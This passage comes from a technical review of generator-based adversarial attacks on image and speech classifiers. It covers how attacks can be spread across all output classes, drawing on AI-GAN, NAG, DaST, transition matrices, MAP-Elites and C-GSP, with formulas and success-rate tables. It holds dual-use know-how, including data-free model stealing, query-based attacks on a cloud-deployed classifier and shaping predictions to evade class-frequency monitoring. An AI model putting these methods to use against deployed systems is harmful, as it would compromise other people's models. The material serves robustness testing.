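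Longer training didn't help. For some GANs the dominant class changed wildly during training, while for another the same class or classes dominated throughout. Different GANs often favoured the same classes, so combining several of them might not fill the gaps. No design reliably avoided collapse. WGAN collapsed prominently on CelebA but only slightly on LSUN, while DCGAN did the reverse.

The GANs also lost variety near the edges of each class. A classifier trained on their pictures was about as accurate as one trained on a hundredth of the real data or less. The lost variety could matter for attacks, since many adversarial inputs lie near a boundary between classes, but Santurkar and colleagues tested only ordinary pictures.

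These GANs date from 2017 or earlier, and collapse isn't inevitable. In *Prescribed Generative Adversarial Networks*, Dieng, Ruiz and colleagues (2019) trained a GAN on 5,000 points from ten equal clusters arranged in a ring, and it missed four clusters. They had deliberately chosen settings that would make it collapse, and they say a GAN with the right settings could fit the ring perfectly. Their own version adds a term that rewards the generator for high entropy in its outputs, and it recovered all ten clusters with the same bad settings.

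This entropy term is computed over pictures, not over the victim's predictions. It can help a generator keep producing the rare classes in its seed set, but it contains no information about where a missing class might be. If the term's weight is too high, the data no longer affect what the generator produces.

Seed sets are usually unbalanced. The survey *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025) reports that GANs often produce only a limited range of examples from a rare class. Giving the generator class labels helps somewhat, but if the labels are unbalanced, the generator may still favour the common classes, and the discriminator can develop the same bias.

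### When could a generator still reach a missing class?

A GAN that reached the theoretical optimum on 20 seeds would output only those 20 pictures. Any useful GAN falls short of that optimum and so makes new pictures, and the victim classifier might assign some of them to a class that the seeds don't cover.

A generator could most plausibly produce a class missing from the seed set by blending classes that are in it. It turns nearby noise vectors into similar pictures, so moving gradually from one vector to another produces a series of intermediate pictures. If the victim classifier labels the first picture "cat" and the last "dog", it might label one in between "fox". This works only if the missing class lies between classes that the seeds cover, and the discriminator tends to suppress blends that look unlike the seeds.

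Asking a conditional generator for the missing class is unlikely to work. These networks usually take the class as a list with one number per class, 1 for the requested class and 0 for the rest. If no seed has the label "bird", the bird entry is 0 in every training example, and the weights attached to it never receive a gradient. A request for "bird" then feeds essentially random numbers into the network. A generator that took descriptions such as "has wings" or "has fur" would have a better chance, since it could combine features learned from other classes.

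*EVAX* provides some indirect evidence on missing classes, though its classes are types of hardware attack rather than the outputs of a victim classifier. Mirbagher Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues (2022) built a detector for attacks on computer processors, such as Spectre and Meltdown. Their conditional GAN takes random noise and the name of an attack type, and outputs 145 readings from the processor's event counters. The discriminator learns to accept real readings that match their label and to reject generated or mislabelled ones. Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues then trained the detector on both real and generated samples.

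In one test, researchers removed all samples of one attack at a time from the training data and checked whether the detector could still recognise it. The detector caught four of the attacks, RDRAND, FlushConflict, Medusa and DRAMA, 95% to 99% of the time. But it failed to detect three others, MicroScope, Leaky Buddies and SMotherSpectre, before they leaked data. After the researchers put samples of those three back, the detector recognised them with at least 99% accuracy.

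Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues conclude that the three missed attacks share some features with the others, but not enough. That fits the idea that a model can generalise to a new class if the class resembles the ones it knows. But this is weak evidence about generators, because the detector only has to decide whether something is an attack, which is much easier than producing an attack of a type missing from training. EVAX also used more event counters than the detector it improved on, so we can't credit all its successes to the GAN.

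### AI-GAN: training without a fixed seed set

A generator doesn't need seeds if it can learn directly from the classifier it attacks. Bai, Zhao and colleagues trained a single generator for all target classes in *AI-GAN* (2020) and extended the tests in *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (2021).

During training, AI-GAN pairs each real picture with a randomly chosen target class. The generator uses both to produce a perturbation, and the victim's response is used to adjust the generator so that the target becomes more likely. A class that an untargeted attack would almost never reach therefore gets as many training attempts as any other. With 100 classes and the batches of 256 pictures that Bai and colleagues used, each target comes up about 2.6 times per step on average.

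During training, AI-GAN also runs a conventional attacker, which takes seven steps of projected gradient descent on real pictures. Its attacks are untargeted and are used to train the discriminator, so they don't give the generator new examples for each target class. The discriminator learns to tell altered pictures from clean ones and to classify altered pictures by their true class, and the attacker's examples make it harder to fool. The generator then has to make both the victim and the discriminator predict the target class.

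AI-GAN covers the classes by drawing targets at random and learning from the victim classifier's gradients. Bai and colleagues argue that the attacker makes the generator stronger, but they don't report results without the attacker, so its contribution isn't clear.

All the success rates below are for targeted attacks on undefended classifiers. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST and by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255 on the other datasets.

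| Data and victim | Average | Lowest class | Highest class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, model A | 99.14% | 97.04% | 99.96% |
| MNIST, model B | 98.50% | 96.26% | 99.45% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 95.39% | 94.34% | 95.90% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet34 | 95.84% | 88.91% | 98.91% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet20 | 90.48% | Heatmap only | Heatmap only |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet32 | 87.76% | Heatmap only | Heatmap only |
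| 50 ImageNet classes, ResNet18 | 92.9% | Heatmap only | Heatmap only |

With ten classes, the successes are spread very evenly across the classes. They are least even on Wide ResNet34, where adversarial inputs for the hardest target class still succeeded nearly 89% of the time.

The evidence for larger numbers of classes is less complete. The 2020 abstract reports success rates of around 90% "among all classes" of CIFAR-100, but this is based on an average of 87.76%, which would be possible even if 12 of the 100 classes had a rate of zero. That is very unlikely, because Bai and colleagues describe every rate on the diagonal of their heatmap as very high, but exact rates are hard to read from shades of colour. The ImageNet test used a random 50 of the 1,000 classes, so it doesn't show whether the method would cover them all.

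AI-GAN also did far worse against classifiers trained on adversarial inputs. Its average success rate was 9.6% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10 and 10.7% to 23.9% on MNIST. The generator had trained only against undefended versions of these classifiers. Bai and colleagues don't break these rates down by class, so it isn't known whether the defences blocked attacks on some target classes more than others.

### Collecting a seed for every class by sampling

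AI-GAN needs gradients from the victim or from a surrogate. An attacker who can see only the victim's predicted class may have to search for seeds by trial and error. Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, worked out how much searching this takes for a face classifier that recognises 307 people. Their attack must start from a picture that the victim already assigns to the target person. To find such pictures, they generated random faces with StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic faces, and recorded the victim's predictions.

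The experiments used two StyleGANs, one trained on FFHQ, a general collection of faces, and the other on CelebA-HQ, the collection of celebrity photographs that the 307 people came from.

| Random faces tried | FFHQ: people found | FFHQ: above 90% confidence | CelebA-HQ: people found | CelebA-HQ: above 90% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 183 | 36 | 242 | 46 |
| 5,000 | 252 | 90 | 301 | 131 |
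| 10,000 | 267 | 111 | 304 | 171 |
| 40,000 | 300 | 168 | 307 | 245 |
| 80,000 | 305 | 200 | 307 | 274 |

If the victim had spread its answers evenly, 1,000 faces would have covered about 295 people. The actual figures were 183 and 242, so some people came up much more often than others. With FFHQ faces, a new person appeared about every five or six queries in the first 1,000, but only once every 8,000 queries in the last 40,000. A generator trained on data similar to the victim's helped a lot, but an attacker may not know what the victim was trained on.

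These pictures are only starting points for attacks. A random face that the victim labels as a certain celebrity may look like that celebrity. To make an attack, Na and colleagues gradually change the face until it resembles someone else, checking at each stage that the victim still labels it as the target. They allowed up to 20,000 queries per attack. At that limit, one attack for each of the 307 people would take about 6.1 million queries, so the 80,000 used for sampling are a small part of the total.

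The attack counts as successful 100% of the time because it never accepts a change that loses the target label. Whether the final face looks like the intended person matters more, and Na and colleagues say that it sometimes doesn't.

### Filling the gaps in the seed set

*Reweighting* gives seeds from rare classes more influence during training. If S_c is the set of seeds that the victim assigns to class c, ℓ(x) is the loss on seed x and w_c is the weight for the class, the total loss is

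$$L = \sum_{c=1}^{K} w_c \sum_{x \in S_c} \ell(x)$$

When S_c is empty, the inner sum is zero, and a larger weight leaves it at zero. The usual weight, one divided by the number of seeds in the class, is then undefined.

In a set of 20 seeds, seven classes might have 8, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 seeds and the other three none. The effective number of classes is then 5.2. Reweighting can raise it to at most 7, but that reweighting gives each of the three lone seeds as much influence as all eight seeds of the largest class combined, so the GAN may learn to reproduce those three pictures almost exactly.

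*Resampling* changes how often each seed appears in training, for example by repeating rare seeds or dropping some common ones. On average, repeating a seed eight times has the same effect as giving it eight times the weight, so resampling has the same limit as weighting.

A GAN can also supply the extra samples. *Fair GANs through model rebalancing for extremely imbalanced class distributions* (2023) uses a GAN to produce a set of faces with equal numbers from each demographic group, then trains the same GAN on that set. This method relies on the GAN already producing realistic faces from every group. It can make a rare group common, but if a GAN never produces attacks that the victim labels "bird", the balanced set can't include any.

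To fill an empty class, the tester needs *targeted seeds*, which come from attacks aimed at that class. Targeting a class is often faster than waiting for it to turn up. In the uneven example, an untargeted attack would need more than 83 successes on average to find all four of the rarest classes, whereas a targeted attack needs one success for each. A targeted attack can be worthwhile even if it usually fails. The transferred attacks in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* reached "road" on a ResNet only 14.6% of the time, but that still produces a seed about every seven attempts. An untargeted attack that landed on "road" once in a thousand successes would take far longer.

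The seed set must contain at least one targeted seed per class, or per pair of classes for pairwise coverage. A GAN will probably need several for each class or pair to learn more than a single image.

A balanced seed set doesn't guarantee balanced attacks. Santurkar and colleagues trained all their GANs on equal numbers of pictures from each class, but the output was still skewed. A generated picture that closely resembles a "bird" seed may also no longer fool the victim, or may fool it into predicting a different class. The tester therefore has to run the GAN's outputs through the victim and count the predicted classes again.

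## How can generated attacks be spread evenly across classes?

Ordinary training losses don't measure how the victim's predictions are spread across classes, even when the seed set is balanced. One remedy is to add such a measure to the loss. Another is to leave the loss unchanged and control the spread by either assigning a target class to each attack or storing the best attack found for every class.

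### Pushing perturbations apart

*NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) trains a generator of universal perturbations. An earlier algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computes one perturbation at a time, and repeated runs give nearly the same one. The NAG generator turns each random vector of ten numbers into its own perturbation, which changes no pixel by more than 10 brightness steps. The victim classifier, with its parameters frozen, takes the place of a discriminator.

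The generator has two losses. The fooling loss is

$$L_f = -\log(1 - q'_c)$$

where c is the class that the victim predicts for the clean photograph and q′_c is the probability it gives that class after the perturbation. In the earlier cat example, this probability fell from 0.67 to 0.39, which lowers the loss from 1.11 to 0.49. Like other untargeted losses, it doesn't depend on which wrong class gains, so it does nothing to spread the attacks.

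For the diversity loss, the attacker adds two different perturbations, δₙ and δₙ′, to the same photograph xₙ and compares the victim's outputs:

$$L_d = -\sum_{n=1}^{B} d\big(f(x_n + \delta_n),\, f(x_n + \delta_{n'})\big)$$

B is the number of photographs in the batch, and d is the cosine distance between the two lists of class probabilities. This distance is 0 if the lists are identical and close to 1 if the victim confidently predicts a different class in each. Training minimises L_f + λL_d, with λ normally set to 1.

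Mopuri and colleagues measured how widely their patterns spread predictions across classes on VGG-F, an ImageNet classifier. The patterns changed 94.1% of its predictions. Over the 50,000 validation photographs, 257 of the 1,000 classes accounted for 95% of the predictions, compared with 173 for the earlier universal perturbation. The most common were jigsaw puzzle, maypole, otter, dome and electric fan. This is an improvement, but the other 743 classes still shared only 5% of the predictions.

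The figure of 257 comes from averaging the results of ten patterns, and the paper doesn't say whether the 173 is also an average. Ten patterns that favour different classes will together cover more classes than any one of them. That is a legitimate advantage of a generator, but a single NAG pattern may spread its results across classes less evenly than the figure suggests.

A separate test on ResNet-50 varied the weight λ.

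| Weight on diversity | Predictions changed | Classes that hold 95% of predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 89.04% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.64% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.26% | 348 |

Raising the weight a hundredfold added 95 classes but lowered the success rate by about 13 percentage points. Some of the added classes may not reflect better attacks, because the count includes photographs whose labels the attack failed to change. The share of these photographs rose from 11% to 24%, and their original labels come from all over ImageNet. Counting classes only among successful attacks would show how much of the gain is real.

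The diversity loss also becomes weak once the attacks reach a fair number of classes. Suppose each perturbation sends a given photograph to one of m equally likely classes, and the victim always puts all its probability on one class. Two independent perturbations then lead to different classes with probability 1 − 1/m, which is also the average cosine distance between the victim's two outputs. This average is 0.5 for two classes, 0.9 for ten, 0.99 for 100 and 0.999 for 1,000. Going from 100 classes to 1,000 improves the loss by less than 1%, so the loss does little to push the generator towards the remaining 900.

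Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, trained a similar generator without any photographs. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise the victim's logit for a chosen class, stopping at a random confidence between 55% and 99%. They made ten of these "class impressions" for each ImageNet class and used them as training images. Making them requires access to the victim's parameters.

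On VGG-F, 212 classes then accounted for 95% of the predictions, again averaged over ten patterns. The success rate of 92.37% was close to NAG's, but on ResNet-152 it was only 60.72%, compared with 87.24% for NAG. Training on ten pictures from every class did not balance the predictions of either generator's attacks, since 95% of them still fell in roughly a quarter of the classes or fewer.

### Varied pictures and varied errors

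The NAG team tried computing the diversity loss on two of the victim's internal layers and on its class probabilities. The average success rates were within about a point of each other, and the team chose the class probabilities because the patterns looked more varied. They chose vectors of ten numbers over longer ones for the same reason.

For class coverage, the victim's class probabilities are a safer measure of variety than visual appearance or distances between its internal features, because they determine the predicted class. Two pictures can look different, or be far apart in the victim's features, and still receive the same label.

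The fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved in 2014 show that images that look alike can reach several classes, and that images that look different can reach the same class. In one run, a single type of image scored highly for three kinds of lizard, and another type scored highly for three kinds of small, fluffy dog. Separate runs found different types of image for the same classes.

Visual variety is still worth having, because a tester may want to find several distinct weaknesses that lead to the same wrong class.

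### Balancing the average prediction

A more direct approach comes from *model extraction*, in which an attacker copies a victim model by sending it inputs and training a surrogate on its outputs. In the *data-free* version, the attacker has no suitable images, so trains a generator to make them. If the generator's images cover only a few classes, the surrogate learns little about the others.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, discourage this with an entropy loss. They average the predicted probabilities over a batch of N pictures and compute

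$$\bar{p}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_{n,j} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{div}} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \bar{p}_j \log \bar{p}_j$$

Here p_{n,j} is the probability of class j for picture n. L_div is the negative entropy of the average prediction, so minimising it pushes the average probability of each class towards 1/K. The coverage score described earlier applies the same formula to counts of predicted classes. Counts give no useful gradient for training a generator, because a small change to a picture usually leaves its predicted class the same, whereas probabilities change smoothly. The attacker can't compute the victim's gradients, so the probabilities come from the surrogate.

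This loss has a serious flaw when used alone. The table uses the example of a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, and a batch of two pictures. The last column shows an extra loss, explained below, that assigns "cat" to one picture and "dog" to the other.

| Predictions (cat, dog) | Average prediction | Entropy of the average | Average loss on assigned labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.01 |
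| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.06 | 2.31 |

The entropy correctly penalises the batch in which both pictures are confidently classified as cats. But it gives the same maximum score to a batch with one clear cat and one clear dog as to a batch of two pictures that the classifier rates as equally likely to be either. A generator trained only on this loss could make every picture ambiguous and never produce a clear example of either class.

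Yuan and colleagues therefore also draw a random label for each picture and add the cross-entropy between the prediction and that label. This loss, shown in the last column, is low only when the classifier confidently assigns each picture the label drawn for it. Another option is to subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the batch average. The result is the logarithm of the Inception Score, the measure of realism in the BigGAN trial, but computed with the classifier under attack.

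The entropy term may be partly redundant, since the random labels already come equally from all classes. When Yuan and colleagues removed it, the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.86% to 76.87%, and its accuracy under a strong attack fell from 39.51% to 38.87%. These figures measure the surrogate's quality, so they are only indirect evidence of how evenly the generated pictures covered the classes.

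*Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) still uses an entropy term, combined with a reward for pictures on which two surrogates disagree. The disagreement is largest when the surrogates confidently predict different classes, so the reward also discourages pictures that are ambiguous to both. After 10 million queries, the copy reached 85.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56.42% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.55% and 77.28% for the victims. The paper doesn't test the method without the entropy term.

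The text of that paper describes the entropy of the batch average, but the printed formula averages the entropies of the individual pictures. Implementing the formula as printed would reward the generator for ambiguous pictures, which is the failure in the second row of the table.

### Why the batch has to be large

A batch of 64 confidently classified pictures can cover at most 64 classes, so the entropy of its average prediction can't exceed ln 64 = 4.16. An even spread over ImageNet's 1,000 classes has an entropy of ln 1000 = 6.91.

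With 64 pictures, the entropy can exceed 4.16 only if the individual predictions become less certain. To reach 6.91, the prediction for each picture would have to spread its probability over about 16 classes. So with a small batch and many classes, the entropy loss conflicts with the loss that encourages confident predictions, and a large weight on entropy can make the attacks worse.

The published experiments avoid this problem because they have few classes. Yuan and colleagues used 256 pictures per batch for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 512 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a batch of 1,000 pictures would cover them all only if the classifier assigned each picture to a different class. A tester could instead keep a running average of the predictions over many batches and reward the generator for producing more pictures that the classifier assigns to the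 less frequently predicted classes.

The entropy loss used in model extraction needs one more change before it can train an attack generator. In model extraction, the pictures have no intended class, so every prediction counts. An attack generator may instead alter real photographs, with equal numbers from each class. If it changes nothing, an accurate victim labels the photographs correctly, so the average prediction is already even and the useless generator gets the best possible entropy score. To avoid this, the tester can remove each picture's true class from the victim's output, rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1, and average those. The loss then measures how evenly the wrong answers are spread, but the generator still needs a separate attack loss to make the victim choose a wrong class.

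### DaST: one branch for each label

The generator in *DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) has a separate branch for every label, followed by layers that all the branches share. To make an image, the attacker draws a noise vector z and a label n, then passes z through branch n and then through the shared layers.

Separate branches don't guarantee separate classes, so DaST also has a *label-control loss*. Ideally it would be the cross-entropy between the victim's prediction and n, but the attacker can't compute gradients through the victim. Zhou and colleagues use the surrogate D in its place:

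$$L_C = \text{CE}\big(D(G(z, n)),\, n\big)$$

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The generator makes a batch of pictures with random labels.
2. The attacker sends them to the victim and records its answers.
3. The surrogate trains to give the same answers.
4. The generator trains on e^(−d) + 0.2 L_C, where d measures how much the victim and the surrogate disagree.

The first part of the generator's loss favours pictures on which the surrogate is still wrong, and the second part, the label-control loss, favours pictures that the surrogate assigns to label n. But when the two classifiers disagree, a picture that the surrogate labels as a 3 gets a different label from the victim. The label-control loss therefore balances the surrogate's predictions directly, but balances the victim's only to the extent that the surrogate matches the victim. Zhou and colleagues expect the victim's labels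 to become more varied as the surrogate improves.

How much the surrogate improves depends on the dataset. On MNIST, it reached 97.82% accuracy when the victim returned probabilities and 83.95% when it returned only the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, it reached 25.15% and 20.35%, where random guessing would give 10%. A surrogate that inaccurate on real photographs may still agree with the victim on the generated pictures, but it may not be a reliable guide to the victim's classes.

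DaST uses its generated pictures to train a surrogate that copies the victim, and Zhou and colleagues say the method can't produce adversarial inputs by itself. Once the surrogate is trained, the attacker runs an ordinary gradient attack on it, starting from real pictures, and transfers the results to the victim.

With the best of four gradient attacks, the transferred inputs fooled the MNIST victim in 96.36% of untargeted attempts and 57.22% of targeted ones. With a surrogate trained on the real MNIST training set, the rates were 85.70% and 37.83%. Zhou and colleagues also attacked a digit classifier that they had deployed on Microsoft's Azure cloud service using its tutorial. When the service returned only labels, the attacks succeeded in 98.35% of untargeted attempts and 71.15% of targeted ones. Training the surrogate for this attack took 20 million queries.

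Balanced probes help train a surrogate that covers every class, but they don't balance the attacks. Untargeted attacks on a perfect copy would cluster in the same classes as they do on the original. The attacker still has to choose targets, and the gap between the untargeted and targeted rates shows how much harder that is. The design also needs one branch per class. Zhou and colleagues tested it on ten classes, and ImageNet would need 1,000 branches.

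### Choosing the distribution in advance

An attacker with a targeted attack that works reasonably well doesn't need a diversity loss, and can instead choose how many pictures to send to each class. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2020) describes how to do this when the attacker wants a particular overall distribution of predictions. The aim is stealth, because a defender who monitors how often each class appears could notice the lopsided results of an ordinary attack.

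Their plan takes the form of a *transition matrix*. The entry tᵢⱼ is the probability that the attacker aims a picture of class i at class j. If pᵢ is the share of incoming pictures that belong to class i and rⱼ is the desired share of predictions for class j, the matrix must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\, t_{ij} = r_j \quad \text{for every } j, \qquad\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{K} t_{ij} = 1 \quad \text{for every } i$$

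The diagonal entries tᵢᵢ represent pictures left in their own class. These are failed attacks, so the attacker looks for the matrix with the smallest diagonal. All the conditions are linear in the unknown entries, so this is a *linear program*, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently.

Suppose the incoming pictures are 150 cats, 100 dogs and 50 birds, and the attacker wants 100 predictions of each class. This plan works:

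| Pictures | Sent to cat | Sent to dog | Sent to bird |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 cats | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 dogs | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| 50 birds | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Total predictions | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Dividing each row by its number of pictures gives the transition matrix, whose rows are (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). Every picture is misclassified, and the predictions are split equally among the three classes.

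Other plans give the same totals. The attacker could send all the dogs to "cat", all the birds to "dog", 50 cats to "dog" and 100 cats to "bird". This plan covers every output class but uses only four of the six possible pairs, and it fails badly if one of those four proves difficult. The simplest of Vadillo and colleagues' four methods therefore also rewards plans that give every pair a small probability, up to 1%.

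Some distributions of predictions are possible only if the attacker leaves some pictures correctly classified. Only the dogs and birds, which make up half of the pictures, can be misclassified as cats. If the attacker wants 80% of predictions to be "cat", at least 30% of all the pictures must be cats that keep their correct label.

### When some targets are out of reach

A distortion limit may prevent some inputs from reaching their target class. Vadillo and colleagues try a targeted attack on every class for each input, discard the classes that fail, and rescale the remaining probabilities before drawing a target. The rescaling changes the class totals. If 40 of the 100 dogs can't reach "bird", all 40 become cats, and the other 60 split into 45 cats and 15 birds, which leaves 110 cats, 100 dogs and 90 birds overall.

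The attacker can correct for this by measuring reachability beforehand. Raising the dog-to-bird probability from 0.25 to about 0.42 sends 25 of the 60 reachable dogs to "bird", which restores the original plan. The other three methods make similar corrections. One loosely caps each probability at the measured share of inputs that can be changed that way, another starts from the measured shares and adjusts them, and the third, which is the most detailed, plans separately for every possible set of reachable classes.

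Vadillo and colleagues tested all four on one-second recordings of spoken commands, with 12 classes, including "silence" and "unknown". They built each matrix from 500 recordings per class and tested it on another 500. They tried an even distribution and 100 random ones.

At the loosest distortion limit, 94.86% of the recordings could be changed to some wrong class. The simplest method fooled the classifier on 94.69% of recordings. The method that adjusts the measured shares came closest to the desired distributions but fooled the classifier less often, on 87.84% of recordings. For the three methods that use reachability, the largest error in any class's share was under 9 percentage points at the looser limits, and the average error was about 3 points. A 9-point error could be large for the class concerned, since an even share among 12 classes is only 8.3%. When the goal was an even distribution,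 however, all four methods came very close to it.

As with NAG's count of classes, the final distribution includes inputs whose labels the attack failed to change. At the tightest limit, fewer than 4% of recordings could fool the classifier, yet the predictions were spread almost perfectly evenly across classes, because the test set was balanced and nearly all recordings kept their correct labels. Vadillo and colleagues point this out. A tester should apply the method only to the successful attacks.

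Trying every class for every input takes 12 attacks per recording here but would take about 1,000 per picture on ImageNet. An attacker could get the same distribution with fewer attacks by drawing a target class first and drawing another only when the attack fails. The most detailed planning method is even harder to scale, because its number of variables can grow as 2^K × K², where K is the number of classes. That is about 590,000 variables for 12 classes and more than 10³⁴ for 100. The other methods need on the order of K² variables, or about a million for ImageNet.

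The matrix works with any targeted attack, and Vadillo and colleagues obtained comparable results with four of them. As future work, they suggest training a GAN to fool the classifier and match the distribution at the same time.

### Keeping the best input for every class

An *archive* has one slot for each class, which makes gaps in coverage visible. Nguyen and colleagues used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm with such an archive, to generate fooling images. At every step, the algorithm mutates a random image from the archive, and the mutated image replaces the stored image in every slot where it scores higher.

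Suppose the best scores so far are 0.60 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.20 for bird. A mutated copy of the best cat image scores 0.45 for cat, 0.15 for dog and 0.40 for bird. An algorithm searching only for cats would discard this copy because it scores lower for cat than its parent. Here it becomes the new best bird image, and later mutations can improve it further. A success in one class never replaces the stored image for another, so the archive can't collapse onto the easy classes as a generator can.

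The team reports that evolving images for one class at a time gave the same results, so the archive mainly reduced computation. The method needs only the classifier's output scores, not its gradients.

An archive with a slot for every class can still lack good images for many of them. When the algorithm mutated individual pixels, the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 21.59% after 20,000 generations. When it evolved regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, though half of the classes still scored lower than that. The archive was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the algorithm represented an image.

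The weakest classes were cats and dogs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned these animals better because ImageNet has many more pictures of them. Their other explanation is that ImageNet has many similar breeds, and an image that looks equally like four kinds of spaniel can't score more than 25% for any of them. This fits the earlier finding that attacked photographs of dogs usually become other dogs. Because it is easy to make the classifier confuse breeds but hard to make it highly confident in one, a tester who requires 99% confidence will report worse coverage for breeds than one who checks only the predicted class.

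*SPOOF*, a December 2025 method for making fooling images, is scored by the share of target classes for which it fools the classifier. Unlike median confidence, this measures output-class coverage directly. Another 2025 approach, based on *network inversion*, trains a generator that takes a label and produces counterfeit inputs that the classifier confidently assigns to that class. This generator can keep making new images for each class, whereas an archive stores only the best one.

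### How the methods compare

| Method | Access to the victim | Classes tested | What the outputs look like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAG | Gradients, plus photographs | 1,000 | Slightly altered photographs |
| *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* | Parameters, no photographs | 1,000 | Slightly altered photographs |
| Entropy balancing | Predicted classes only | 10 and 100 | Probes that need not be recognisable |
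| DaST | Predicted classes or probabilities | 10 | Probes, then altered real pictures |
| Transition matrices | Whatever the targeted attack needs | 12 | Slightly altered recordings |
| MAP-Elites | Output scores | 10 and 1,000 | Mostly unrecognisable images |

None of these methods has produced recognisable attacks spread evenly over 1,000 classes. NAG's perturbed photographs are still recognisable, but nearly all the predictions fall in a quarter of the classes. For most ImageNet classes, MAP-Elites found images that the classifier labelled with high confidence, but a person would usually see no object in them, so they don't show which real objects the classifier confuses.

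Assigning targets is the most reliable of these approaches for a tester who needs valid attacks on every class, because the tester can set the number of attempts for each class and see which ones fail. Diversity and entropy losses are more useful when the generator has no target input, or when the tester wants varied probes and doesn't mind which class each one reaches. The main difficulty with assigning targets is that the targeted attack has to be fast enough to run on many pictures and strong enough to reach the difficult classes.

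## Can one generator be aimed at any class on request?

A conditional generator takes a photograph and a target class and outputs a perturbation for that pair. One such generator could replace the 1,000 single-target generators otherwise needed to cover every ImageNet class.

### Training on random targets

As with AI-GAN, the attacker draws a random target class c for each training photograph x. The generator G learns to minimise

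$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,c}\big[-\log f_c\big(x + G(x, c)\big)\big] \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \lVert G(x, c) \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

Here f_c is the surrogate's probability for class c, and ε is the perturbation budget. This would be the usual loss for a single-target generator if c were fixed. Because c is random, a generator that pushes every photograph towards the same class has a high loss. If a generator's output doesn't depend on c, its average loss is lowest when the surrogate gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The average therefore can't fall below ln K, which is 2.1 for eight classes and 6.9 for 1,000.

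However, missing a single class adds less to the average loss as K grows. Suppose a generator succeeds perfectly on every class but one, and the surrogate gives that class a probability of 0.001 when the attacker requests it. The failure adds 6.9/K to the average loss, which is 0.86 with eight classes but 0.007 with 1,000. A generator for 1,000 classes can therefore fail on a few of them and still have a low average loss.

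Two other early generators differ from AI-GAN mainly in how they receive the label. MAN, from 2019, mixes the target label into the generator's intermediate features and covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes with one network. CAG, from 2020, learns a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each class and gives the generator the requested target's embedding.

### How C-GSP takes a target

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, note that MAN's developers had found it hard to transfer attacks to other classifiers with so many classes. Their own generator, *C-GSP*, was designed for transfer. It produces a perturbation in five steps:

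1. The attacker writes the target as a list of zeros with a 1 for the requested class.
2. A small network turns this list into a shorter vector w.
3. An encoder turns the photograph into a grid of features.
4. The generator attaches a copy of w to the features at every position in the grid.
5. The remaining layers turn the combined grid into a raw output r for each pixel value, and the perturbation is ε tanh(r).

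The tanh function keeps every change within the limit ε. If ε is 16 brightness steps, a raw output of 0.5 becomes a change of 7.4, and a raw output of 3 becomes 15.9. Clipping would enforce the same limit, but an output beyond the limit would receive no gradient, so training couldn't correct it.

C-GSP has no discriminator. It can blur the perturbation slightly, in training and in the final attack, to improve transfer to classifiers trained on adversarial inputs.

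Yang and colleagues trained one generator for eight target classes, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and attacked 1,000 photographs with a budget of 16. They compared it with CD-AP, an earlier design that needs a separate generator for each target, and with Logit, an iterative attack that takes 300 gradient steps per photograph.

| Attack | Generators for eight targets | Six ordinary classifiers | Three adversarially trained classifiers | Time per photograph |
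| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit | None | 3.2% | 0.2% | 3,900 ms |
| CD-AP | 8 | 45.1% | 1.6% | 15 ms |
| CD-AP, blurred after training | 8 | 22.6% | 5.1% | 15 ms |
| C-GSP | 1 | 51.1% | 36.4% | 15 ms |

All of these rates are for transferred attacks, and each is an average over the same eight target classes, so they leave out the other 992 classes of ImageNet.

One C-GSP generator did better than eight CD-AP generators, but this doesn't show that sharing a network between classes helps. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the tanh step and the blurring during training, and a single-target generator could use both.

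C-GSP seems to transfer well because its perturbations contain shapes typical of the target class. Three other classifiers received the perturbations without the photographs, rescaled into full-contrast pictures. Their average confidence in the target class was between 0.35 and 0.46, compared with below 0.01 for perturbations from an iterative attack.

### What an average over eight classes can hide

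Yang and colleagues don't report success rates for each target class. When every class gets the same number of attempts, though, a high average limits how badly any one of them can have done. If the average over K classes is a, the lowest rate is at least

$$1 - K(1 - a)$$

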